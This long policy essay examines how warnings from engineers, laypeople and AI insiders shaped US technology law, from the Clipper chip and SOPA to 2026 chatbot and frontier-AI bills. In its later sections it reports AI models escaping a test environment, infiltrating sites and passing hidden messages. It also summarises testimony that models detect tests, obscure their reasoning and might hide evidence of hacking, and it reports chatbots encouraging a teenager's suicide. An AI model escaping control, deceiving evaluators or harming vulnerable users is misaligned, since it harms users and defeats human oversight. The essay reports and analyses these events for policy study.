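In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls so strongly that nobody, including the police, could practically listen in. The FBI was already worried, and warned in a classified report that year that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities" (Jarvis and Martin, *A Milestone in Encryption Control*). The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed an alternative called the Clipper chip. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 (White House, *Statement by the Press Secretary*, 1993).

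The chip used key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key that unlocks a message. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, later described the details in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Two phones with Clipper chips agreed on a new 80-bit key for each call. Each chip also sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which contained the chip's serial number, a copy of the call's key locked with a key unique to that chip, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors. Police with a court order would record the call, open the LEAF and send the serial number to two agencies, each of which held a share of the chip's unique key. The police could then combine the shares to unlock the call's key and then the call.

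The system depended on callers sending a genuine LEAF, so a chip would not decrypt a call until it had received one that looked valid. But the receiving chip did not have the other chip's serial number or unique key, so it could check only the checksum, which was 16 bits long and had just 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Blaze showed that someone could feed random LEAFs to a chip until one passed, which took about that many tries, and then send the fake. The other phone would accept it and the encryption would work as usual, but police who opened the LEAF would find nothing useful.

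The NSA had given Blaze the hardware he tested and agreed that he could publish. The New York Times put his finding at the top of its front page. NIST (1994), the government's standards institute, replied that the chip still met its "basic design objective" of secure calls that police could lawfully tap. That was true for callers who didn't tamper with the chip, but criminals had the most reason to do so.

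The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the proposal died in 1996 because of public opposition and flaws like the one Blaze found. Jarvis and Martin give technical criticism much less credit. They interviewed eleven participants, including NSA officials, privacy advocates and executives, and none named Blaze's paper as the decisive reason. The administration kept pushing a version called key recovery, in which private firms could hold the keys, until about 1997.

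Most of those interviewed credited the software industry, which argued that foreigners would not buy American products if the US government could unlock them. A trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, recalled that officials could hear industry's arguments "more easily" than those about privacy. The interviewees were recalling events 25 years later, and only about a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to talk. But the policy lasted three years after Blaze's paper, and that supports their account.

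Technical criticism still seems to have weakened the government's position. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), by Blaze and other cryptographers, concluded that any such system would introduce substantial risks and costs. Jim Dempsey, a privacy advocate, told Jarvis and Martin that officials could no longer say "we know what we're doing. Trust us." He worked for the group that had coordinated the report, which had industry funding, so he had reason to rate it highly.

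By the end of the decade, the government had relaxed its export rules and strong encryption was spreading. The FBI's fears did not come true at first. Blaze noted that police had encountered encryption in only 6 of 3,194 wiretaps in the latest yearly count, and it had never kept them from the evidence. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when Clipper came out, thinks criminals and terrorists have since begun to misuse strong encryption as the agency predicted. The cryptographers' fear of built-in access also gained support in 2024, when Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies and copied data that police had requested under court orders.

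### The Communications Decency Act

Laypeople gave the warning that led to the first major US law on internet content. Senator James Exon of Nebraska asked a friend to download some of the rawest pornography online, put printouts in a blue folder, and invited colleagues to look at it on the Senate floor. His bill would make it a crime to knowingly make "indecent" material available online to anyone under 18. According to Time's *Online Erotica*, few senators wanted to cast a televised vote that might later be called pro-pornography, and on June 14, 1995, they passed the measure 84 to 16. Senator Patrick Leahy had proposed that Congress study the internet first (Thaler 1995, *From the Senate floor*). The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 1995) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee held its first hearing on children's access to such material on July 24, nearly six weeks after the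 vote.

Exon was right that the pictures existed and that children could reach them, but his first draft would have made internet providers criminally liable for obscene messages that merely passed through their systems. Time's reporter thought this would have put the entire internet at risk. Exon revised that part but kept the word "indecent."

Twelve days after the vote, Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that 83.5 percent of photographs on the internet were pornographic. He stressed the source, according to the Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995): "I want to emphasize that this is Carnegie Mellon University." He added that the study was not by "some religious organization." But Martin Rimm had done the research as an undergraduate in electrical engineering, and the law journal that published it did not use peer review. 21stC's *Cyberporn study* explains that Rimm had mostly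 surveyed adult bulletin boards and then generalized. According to the R Street Institute's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power*, Mike Godwin, a lawyer at EFF, compared this to surveying adult bookstores in Times Square and applying the results to Barnes & Noble.

Grassley dropped Rimm from his list of hearing witnesses after the university announced an investigation. The study cannot explain the Senate's vote, which came first. But Grassley trusted a false number because of the university attached to it, which shows how relying on credentials can mislead a legislator. Lawyers, academics and ordinary internet users found the errors within weeks by reading the paper.

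President Clinton signed Exon's measure in February 1996 as part of a larger telecommunications law. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down its bans on sending indecent material to minors and on displaying "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Much of the ruling rested on facts about how the internet worked, which a lower court had collected and both parties largely accepted. Nobody had an effective way to check the age of people reading email, newsgroups or chat rooms. A website could ask for a credit card, but this was practical only for businesses. A museum that posted nudes by Edward Weston, or a charity that posted safer-sex advice, could not comply without taking the material down. The justices also thought that parents would soon have reasonably effective filtering software, and they noted the lack of detailed findings or hearings in Congress.

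Exon had defended the law after the lower court ruled against it in 1996. He wrote that some sites already used credit cards or adult PINs to keep children out, and that the law required only reasonable and effective steps. His argument looks better now. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and it stressed how much the internet had changed since 1997. Congress had acted early on a real problem, but it wrote a law that the technology of the time could not support.

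The same 1996 act included Section 230, which Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote because two court rulings had made online services legally safer if they removed nothing. The first excused CompuServe, which did not review what users posted. Then in 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Section 230 says that the law will not treat online services as the publishers of what their users post, and it protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The Supreme Court left Section 230 in force because nobody had challenged it.

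Cox and Wyden understood the technology and the incentive they were correcting, but what followed went further than that correction. In November 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online from a lawsuit by a man whose phone number someone had posted in fake advertisements joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, even though he had told the company about the ads. Cox (2020) argues that much of what people have said about the law this century contradicts its plain language. Companies came to rely on the protection, and critics blamed it for giving companies little reason to deal with harms they knew about.

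### How blocking a website would have worked

In 2011, film and music companies warned Congress about foreign websites that gave away their work. *SOPA has strong support* (2011), from Rep. Amodei's office, put the cost of intellectual property theft at more than $100 billion a year. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act would have let courts order payment companies and advertisers to cut off such sites. Engineers objected mostly to other provisions, which dealt with the domain name system (DNS).

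Computers find each other by number. When someone types "senate.gov," their computer requests the matching number from a DNS server, usually one that their internet provider runs. Under the bills, a court could have ordered providers to stop their servers from giving out the number for a pirate site. The Senate bill would also have sent the user to a government notice.

Attackers can use the same trick to send people to a fake bank, and engineers had spent over fifteen years developing a defense called DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC). A domain's owner signs its DNS records with a secret key, and the user's computer checks the signature. In *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements*, Crocker, Dagon and colleagues (2011) explained why this conflicted with the Senate bill. A provider cannot sign for the pirate site, so a browser that checks signatures would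 reject the government's notice as a forgery. If the provider instead gave no answer, the browser could not tell a court order from an attack. If programmers then let the browser accept an unsigned answer whenever a signed one failed to arrive, attackers could defeat DNSSEC by blocking the signed ones.

Crocker and colleagues acknowledged that few programs yet checked these signatures, so most of the conflict was still to come. They also argued that blocking would not work, because the pirate site would still be online and users could reach it by switching to any of tens of millions of other DNS servers. After US officials seized the domain of a sports-streaming site, rojadirecta.com, its replacement at rojadirecta.es soon had about as much traffic.

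One of these engineers wrote in CircleID (2011) that they all owned copyrights and did not believe that "content wants to be free." Some worked for companies with a commercial interest in DNS, including Verisign, which runs the .com domain. But other specialists could check every step of the argument against the published design of DNSSEC.

### "Maybe we ought to ask some nerds"

When the House Judiciary Committee met to amend SOPA on December 15, 2011, members had a new letter from 83 internet engineers and another from Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols and by then worked for Google (Infojustice). Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that the committee had held only one hearing, with one witness against the bill (House Judiciary Committee, *Markup of H.R. 3261, Stop Online Piracy Act*, 2011). Representative Darrell Issa asked for another hearing with technical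 experts.

Several members joked about their own ignorance. Representative Jason Chaffetz said, "Maybe we ought to ask some nerds about what this really does," according to eWeek's *House Defeats Amendment to Drop DNS Blocking From Stop Online Piracy Act*. Lofgren said she aspired to be a nerd, and Issa said he was one (The Next Web (2011)). Representative Mel Watt said that he was not a nerd and not the person to argue about the technology, but that he thought the security experts were exaggerating. He voted against the amendment to remove DNS blocking, which failed.

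Watt's side had technical sources too. Representative Bob Goodlatte quoted analysts who defended DNS filtering, as one of them recounts in High Tech Forum's *SOPA Hearing DNS Filtering Discussion*. The engineers were more credible on this question because some of them had designed and run the DNS. The bill's sponsor, Lamar Smith, had already made a concession to them by adding a clause that barred courts from requiring anything that would impair the security of the DNS. Issa pointed out that blocking names was still the only way to comply with the bill.

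### Engineers, protesters and money

The committee put off the rest of its work until the new year, and the order of events in January suggests what persuaded Congress. On January 12, Leahy, who sponsored the Senate bill, offered to set its DNS provisions aside for study. The next day, Smith said he would remove DNS blocking from SOPA. On January 14, White House officials announced that they would not support a bill that tampered with the DNS, and gave the same reasons as the engineers. Wikipedia and thousands of other sites did not go dark in protest until January 18. Google covered its logo with a black bar and gathered millions of signatures. By ProPublica's count, the number of members publicly opposed to the bills rose from 31 to 101 in about a day. Two days after the blackout, those leading the effort in each chamber shelved the bills, and Congress never took them up again.

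The engineers' argument therefore probably explains why DNS blocking was dropped first, since a general fear of angry voters gives no reason to single out that provision. It doesn't explain why the bills failed, because by then their sponsors had already agreed to give up what the engineers objected to most. The argument also wasn't enough by itself in December, when the committee heard it and voted it down.

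The two influences are hard to separate completely. Websites had been organizing protests since November, and Reddit had announced its blackout two days before Leahy's offer. Film studios and record companies had lobbied for the bills, and Google had lobbied against them. Google spent about $5 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2012, more than three times as much as a year earlier, though some of that went to other issues. Technology companies could also present their case to hundreds of millions of users for free. Without these companies, the engineers might have won on DNS and the rest of the bill might still have passed, which several of the engineers would have welcomed.

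Events since then have supported some of the engineers' predictions. Courts in Britain and many other countries have ordered providers to block pirate sites, and the DNS has kept working. But in October 2024 Italy's anti-piracy system accidentally blocked part of Google Drive, the kind of collateral damage Crocker and colleagues had warned about. In January 2025 Lofgren herself introduced a bill to let American courts order large DNS operators to block foreign pirate sites. She evidently thinks Congress can write such a law safely, but her colleagues were not voting on that question in 2011.

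### Leaving electronic commerce to industry

On July 1, 1997, five days after the ruling on Exon's law, President Clinton and Vice President Gore published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first two principles were that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. The administration wanted companies to regulate themselves on privacy, and warned that pressure for government to step in would grow if they did not.

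In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission reported that, in a random sample of commercial websites that collected personal information, only about 20 percent had at least partly adopted all four basic privacy practices: telling people what they collected, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see it and keeping it secure. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a privacy law. Congress had protected the data of children under 13 in 1998, but it did not pass a general privacy law after the commission's request or after the 2018 hearing with Mark Zuckerberg.

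At a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had faced the same choice over social media and that "we failed to seize that moment." He said the results included predators online and toxic content that exploited children. Other senators from both parties agreed that Congress had acted too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Blumenthal later sponsored a child-safety bill for chatbots.

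There is some good evidence that social media did harm. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that did not. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. But a National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that research had not shown that social media changed adolescents' health across the whole population.

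Blumenthal's argument is incomplete without an example of a law that Congress could have passed and that would have reduced the harm from social media. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin suspected that students felt worse because they compared themselves with their peers, and the privacy law that the commissioners wanted would have done little about that. Congress tried to protect children early with Exon's law, but it failed in court. The argument is stronger for privacy itself, because the government had set out what it expected of companies, found that most fell short, and still did nothing.

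Defenders of light rules reply that the gains were very large. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) found that the median American user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month and about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. Strict rules also have drawbacks. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that after Europe's privacy regulation took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and launches of new ones fell by half.

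The figure for Facebook may overstate its benefits. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found that college students wanted to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram by themselves, but on average would have paid to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included. Many used the apps mainly because others did. The figure for search engines doesn't have this problem, but a privacy law or a rule about children's accounts would have left most of the value of search intact. The strongest case for light rules concerns Section 230, since few companies would have let strangers post freely if each post could bring a lawsuit.

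### Advice on how and advice on whether

The engineers who opposed DNS blocking told Congress how one provision would work, while the companies that promised to protect privacy advised it on whether to legislate at all. Technical literacy is good evidence that the first kind of advice is sound. Whether a redirected DNS answer carries a valid signature can be checked, and a legislator who cannot check it can find many people who can, including some with no stake in the bill. Congress can also act on the advice without giving up its aim, by deleting the provision and keeping the rest of the bill.

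A company that says it will regulate itself is predicting its own behavior, often with a lot of money at stake. Its engineers' knowledge adds little to that prediction, and legislators may need years to find out whether it was right. A company's advice can also change for no obvious technical reason. At the May 2023 hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that a new agency license the most powerful models. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

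The Clipper dispute shows that legislators should not simply ignore companies on whether to have a policy at all. The software industry argued against this one on grounds of profit, and the government's retreat has mostly turned out well. But Baker told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim that foreigners would refuse the products, and he thought companies might have solved the problem by letting each country hold the keys for products sold there. Officials accepted a market forecast they had hardly tested from companies that stood to gain by it. They had better reason to trust the National Research Council, which had no products to sell and had concluded in 1996 that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed its disadvantages.

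A legislator can sometimes tell the two kinds of advice apart by asking what amendment would satisfy the speaker. Crocker and colleagues' answer was to remove the DNS provisions and keep the others. No amendment would have satisfied the cryptographers who opposed key escrow, because they thought every version would create a new weakness. That was still a sound claim about how the technology works. But as Jarvis and Martin point out, officials also had to decide whether to accept that weakness in exchange for easier wiretaps, which was not a technical question.

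## AI warnings from bereaved parents and from company insiders

Most of the people who shaped early internet law had built the technology or hoped to profit from it. Congress has since heard warnings about AI from two groups. In September 2025 it heard from parents whose children had died or been harmed after long conversations with chatbots. They were lay witnesses, who testify from experience of a harm rather than from technical training. A year later it heard from insiders, current or former employees of AI companies, who said that the systems they were building might kill everyone. Under a strict test of technical literacy, Congress would have heard the insiders but not the parents. The parents' warning led to a bill that a Senate committee approved unanimously, while the insiders' warning has so far led mostly to new proposals.

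### What the parents said

Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. On September 16, Raine told senators that ChatGPT began by helping Adam with homework and then "turned itself into a confidant and then a suicide coach," as O'Brien (2025) reports in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach'*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died in February 2024. She said that chatbots made by Character Technologies had sexually groomed him. A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe said her son's behavior had changed after long conversations with the same company's chatbots, and that he now lived in a residential treatment facility.

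Raine's warning depended on what ChatGPT had written to Adam, which a court can check against the record of their conversations. It did not depend on Raine's phrase, which, taken literally, gives the chatbot intentions, as Senator Murphy's chemistry post did. Garcia's wording would have satisfied Murphy's critics, because she said the chatbots were "designed by an AI company to seem human, to gain his trust," which put the responsibility on the people who made them.

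The parents were less able to say how often such deaths happen or what causes them. A teenager already in despair may turn to a chatbot, so a death that follows does not prove that the chatbot caused it. Specialists were due to address some of this at the same hearing, including an expert from the American Psychological Association and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which studies young people's use of media. The group had found that more than 70 percent of American teenagers had used chatbots for companionship and that half used them regularly.

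The companies were also under pressure before anyone testified. The week before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and sent letters to six companies. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI promised to try to detect users under 18 and to let parents set "blackout hours." Josh Golin of Fairplay, a child-safety group, told O'Brien that such announcements were a common tactic just before a damaging hearing.

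### The GUARD Act

In October, about six weeks after the hearing at most, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act. It had four main parts:

- Companies could not offer minors AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a personal or emotional relationship.
- Companies would have to verify users' ages.
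- Chatbots would have to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials.
- A company would commit a crime if it knowingly or recklessly gave minors a chatbot that engaged in sexually explicit conduct or encouraged them to kill themselves, hurt themselves or commit violence.

More than 400 parents wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee before it voted, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026). Garcia and Maria Raine, Adam's mother, were in the room when the committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026. In a release from his office, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, Sen. Richard Blumenthal said the bill had "directly resulted" from his work with Hawley, including the parents' hearing. But he also said the two had begun working on AI in 2023, so the parents reached senators who were already looking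 for a bill to write.

The bill's best-known provision, a ban on companion apps for minors, would cover the app Sewell used. Adam used ChatGPT, and the bill does not fully ban general chatbots for minors, according to Medill (2026), a news service at Northwestern University's journalism school. For a boy like Adam, the bill's criminal penalties would matter more than the ban. A California law that took effect in January 2026 addresses his situation more directly by requiring chatbot providers to detect signs of suicidal thinking and direct users to help.

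### Who would have to show identification

Civil-liberties groups objected mainly to the bill's wording. It defines a chatbot as any system whose answers are not "fully predetermined" by its developers, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*. That definition excludes old customer-service programs with scripted replies but covers almost everything companies have since built on language models, whether harmful or harmless. Critics feared it would keep children from using a chatbot to do homework or contact a shop's customer service.

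A company could be fined up to $100,000 per violation, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) predicted that companies unsure of the law would simply block minors. The critics thought minors might even be blocked from search engines. Adults would be affected too, because a company can't identify children without checking everyone. The Record reported that users would have to provide identification, biometric data or financial data every time they talked to an AI companion.

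Some policy analysts doubted that such measures work. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argued that many bills copied age checks and blanket bans that had already proved ineffective for social media. She preferred parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

Blumenthal told the committee that senators would "hear a lot about the First Amendment" from companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists," and he urged them to listen to the parents and children instead. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the harm is trivial, but EFF had agreed that young people need protection from genuinely harmful products. His answer does not explain why the definition had to be so broad or how a company could check ages without collecting sensitive data. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in favor of age checks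 on pornographic websites helps the sponsors somewhat, but it concerned material that states may keep from minors, and most chatbot conversations don't involve such material.

The parents could give a credible warning without technical literacy, but the people drafting the bill needed it. A grieving father cannot be expected to know which legal definition would cover a companion app but exclude a homework helper. An engineer could have told the committee's staff that the phrase "fully predetermined" would not separate the two.

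The bill had committee approval but was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate in June, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026), and Congress had not enacted it by early December. The House passed a different package of online child-safety measures in late June. On August 5 a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

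### A resignation and a week of alarm

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build systems that improve themselves. Two researchers still at Anthropic backed him up. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks added that this could happen within the next few years.

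Coxon's post was mainly a claim about what AI developers believe, and an insider is a very good source on that. His colleagues directly confirmed it in their replies. By Goldman's reasoning, those replies are much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because colleagues who read the same research and talk every day are unlikely to have reached it independently.

The warning also followed a real incident, so nobody had to rely on Coxon's word that models sometimes escape their developers' control. OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. They had also taken over a German wiki for two months, and six research groups said the models had passed messages through at least ten other sites that OpenAI had not disclosed (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate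 briefing on AI dangers*).

Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, but they differed on what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the kill-switch bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence.

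House leaders did very little. The chamber had four working days left before the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use one of them for a bill on data centers. He also warned against an emergency session, according to eNCA. President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Senate was more receptive. Its Republican leader, John Thune, said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without falling behind in the AI race, according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Senator Rick Scott, another Republican, doubted that Congress could manage it, since it had not passed a budget either.

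Some Democrats were unmoved too. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." In this lawmaker's experience, people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker objected to the content of the warning and did not question whether Coxon knew how AI works. Distrusting extreme predictions is reasonable up to a point, because most predictions of the end of the world have been false, but legislators who rely on this test will dismiss a true prediction of catastrophe as readily as a false one. The committee would have trouble telling the two apart unless its staff studied AI extensively, which the same lawmaker said would be "a waste" when a proposed select committee could do so.

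### The briefing and the testimony

Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on September 16 with three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. None of them was from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, so senators would hear from technically literate people who had no AI company to defend. But the speakers did not include a prominent skeptic, and because the meeting was private, nobody outside the room could correct their mistakes.

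On September 30 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting at OpenAI, testified in public to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. He had left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, and now runs a research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In the version he published, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. Senators will be able to check that forecast, unlike Murphy's "Something is coming."

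He argued that AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies, which are training it to do the rest of the research. If they succeed, people will depend on AI-written explanations to understand what their own company is doing. Meanwhile, he argued, it is becoming harder to notice when a model is pursuing the wrong goal. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test is a less reliable guide to how they will behave elsewhere. The written reasoning that researchers use to follow a model's thinking is becoming less informative. And models are getting good enough at hacking that they might hide the evidence.

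Kokotajlo then proposed two remedies. The first was much greater openness about incidents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents, and had six days on OpenAI's premises to do it. The second remedy was to cut the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research and development, from around half at OpenAI and Anthropic to perhaps 10 percent. It takes technical knowledge to see why this cut would slow automation and still leave the companies able to serve customers.

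### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added his own warning on September 12 in an essay asking companies to slow down. On November 30 he proposed measures to Congress, including mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, again spoke of "regulatory capture." He said large companies could absorb the fixed costs, but the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customize. Yann LeCun had made much the same charge in 2025.

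Other Republicans disliked the warnings themselves. Senator Bernie Moreno complained about Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary" in a letter to him (Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*). Senator John Curtis said it was hard to imagine a group more "out of touch with everyday Americans" than the AI industry. The conservative magazine National Review reported that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

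People who want strict regulation also suspected Anthropic of self-interest. In October, a draft bill that the company had been circulating leaked. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than a bill already before the House and thought it read as though business interests had won. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a step Anthropic had broadly opposed. A company official later retreated from parts of the draft.

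These criticisms apply to Amodei far more than to Coxon, who gave up his equity when he left, or to Kokotajlo, who wanted the companies to do less of the work that gives them their lead. Kokotajlo also suggested that if the companies meant what they said, their progress toward automating research would slow measurably. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by six weeks. That was some sacrifice, but the delay is too short to settle whether the company meant what it said.

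Raine and Garcia also had an interest, since they were suing the companies they testified about. A senator did not need to dismiss their evidence, or Amodei's, because of such interests, but could reasonably have wanted to see their children's conversations with the chatbots.

### Where the frontier bills stood in December

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was the mildest and set no binding federal safety standards.

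The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, went furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people, and let a federal testing center limit how fast models' abilities grow. That last power addresses the danger Kokotajlo and Amodei had described. The draft's three backers include Representative Don Beyer, who has studied machine learning, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican; neither of the other two bills had a Republican sponsor. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues considered a very long wait.

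Coxon was not responsible for all of this. Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, more than six weeks before Coxon resigned, with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees had cleared eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The White House also did more than its language suggested. AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord there on September 29, and a White House task force later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

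### Why one warning got further

| | Parents | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Senate hearing, September 16, 2025 | Coxon's post, September 8, 2026 |
| Bills that followed | GUARD Act, within about six weeks | MONITOR Act and SAFE AI draft, after about 12 weeks |
| Progress | Committee approval, 22 to 0, after seven and a half months | The two newest bills were days old in early December |
| Remedy | A ban on companions for minors, age checks, disclosure and criminal penalties | At first anything from a kill switch to a ban on superintelligence, later government testing and power to block models |
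| Main objections | Definition too broad, age checks a threat to privacy | Prediction too extreme, rules that favor large companies |

Much of the gap in votes may be due to timing. By December 4, 87 days had passed since Coxon's post. The GUARD Act had not received a committee vote 87 days after the parents' hearing either. A fair comparison of committee votes will not be possible until late April 2027. But the comparison also depends on the starting date. AI researchers had been warning publicly about human extinction since at least 2023, and if the count starts then, the insiders have waited much longer than the parents did.

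Two bills written by Hawley and Blumenthal allow a closer comparison. One is the GUARD Act (S. 3062), and the other is a frontier AI bill (S. 2938) that would have the government test advanced models for loss of control. The Senate numbers bills in order, so the frontier bill came first. The Judiciary Committee, on which both men sit, approved the GUARD Act in April 2026. In September they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the frontier bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bills had the same sponsors and the frontier bill had more time, so neither factor can explain the difference in their progress.

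Several other things can explain the senators' response. Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer were identifiable victims whose mothers were sitting in the committee room, while the catastrophe Coxon described would affect everyone and so had no particular victims. The boys had already died, so senators did not have to estimate a probability before deciding that something was wrong. The Hugging Face breach had also already happened, but it harmed websites rather than children.

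Child safety also draws support from both parties, whoever testifies. A Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act in August 2026 (Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), and the bill grew out of worries about social media, not chatbots. But the Associated Press noted that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had repeatedly stalled, so the appeal of child safety gets bills through committee more reliably than into law. In a March framework, the White House also endorsed parental controls and protections for minors against sexual and self-harm content, but Trump called the danger of AI taking over a hoax.

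Technology companies were helping to write state safety rules for chatbots while trying to exempt some of their main products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026). On frontier models, the companies asked for regulation but disagreed about what form it should take. In September, OpenAI supported talks in the Senate Commerce Committee that Anthropic and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).

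The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much the speakers' technical literacy mattered, or whether it helped or hurt them. They do show that legislators do not listen only to experts, since witnesses without technical standing can help win a unanimous committee vote. Expertise is also not enough to get a law passed quickly, since a warning from people who build frontier models did not produce one. The comparison cannot show that the GUARD Act would be a better law than the SAFE AI Act, because a bill can advance because of sympathy and still contain a bad definition.

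Some of the groups involved no longer treat the two warnings as competing. On September 16, 2026, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" and asking for binding standards on advanced AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Common Sense Media, which had sent a witness to the parents' hearing, and groups that campaign on extinction risk.

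Any of these bills that have not become law will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, as Democrats take control. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and the GUARD Act will need another committee vote.

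## What moves legislators, measured in hearing records and experiments

The parents and the insiders are only two cases, too few to show what legislators usually respond to. Political scientists have looked for patterns in much larger sets of records, such as witness lists, the research that committees cite, and members' online posts. Others have run experiments, giving different information to randomly chosen officials and observing what they did.

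### Who testified about AI

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes to find out which beliefs about AI the participants shared. Leach concluded that the technology industry had largely shaped how senators understood AI.

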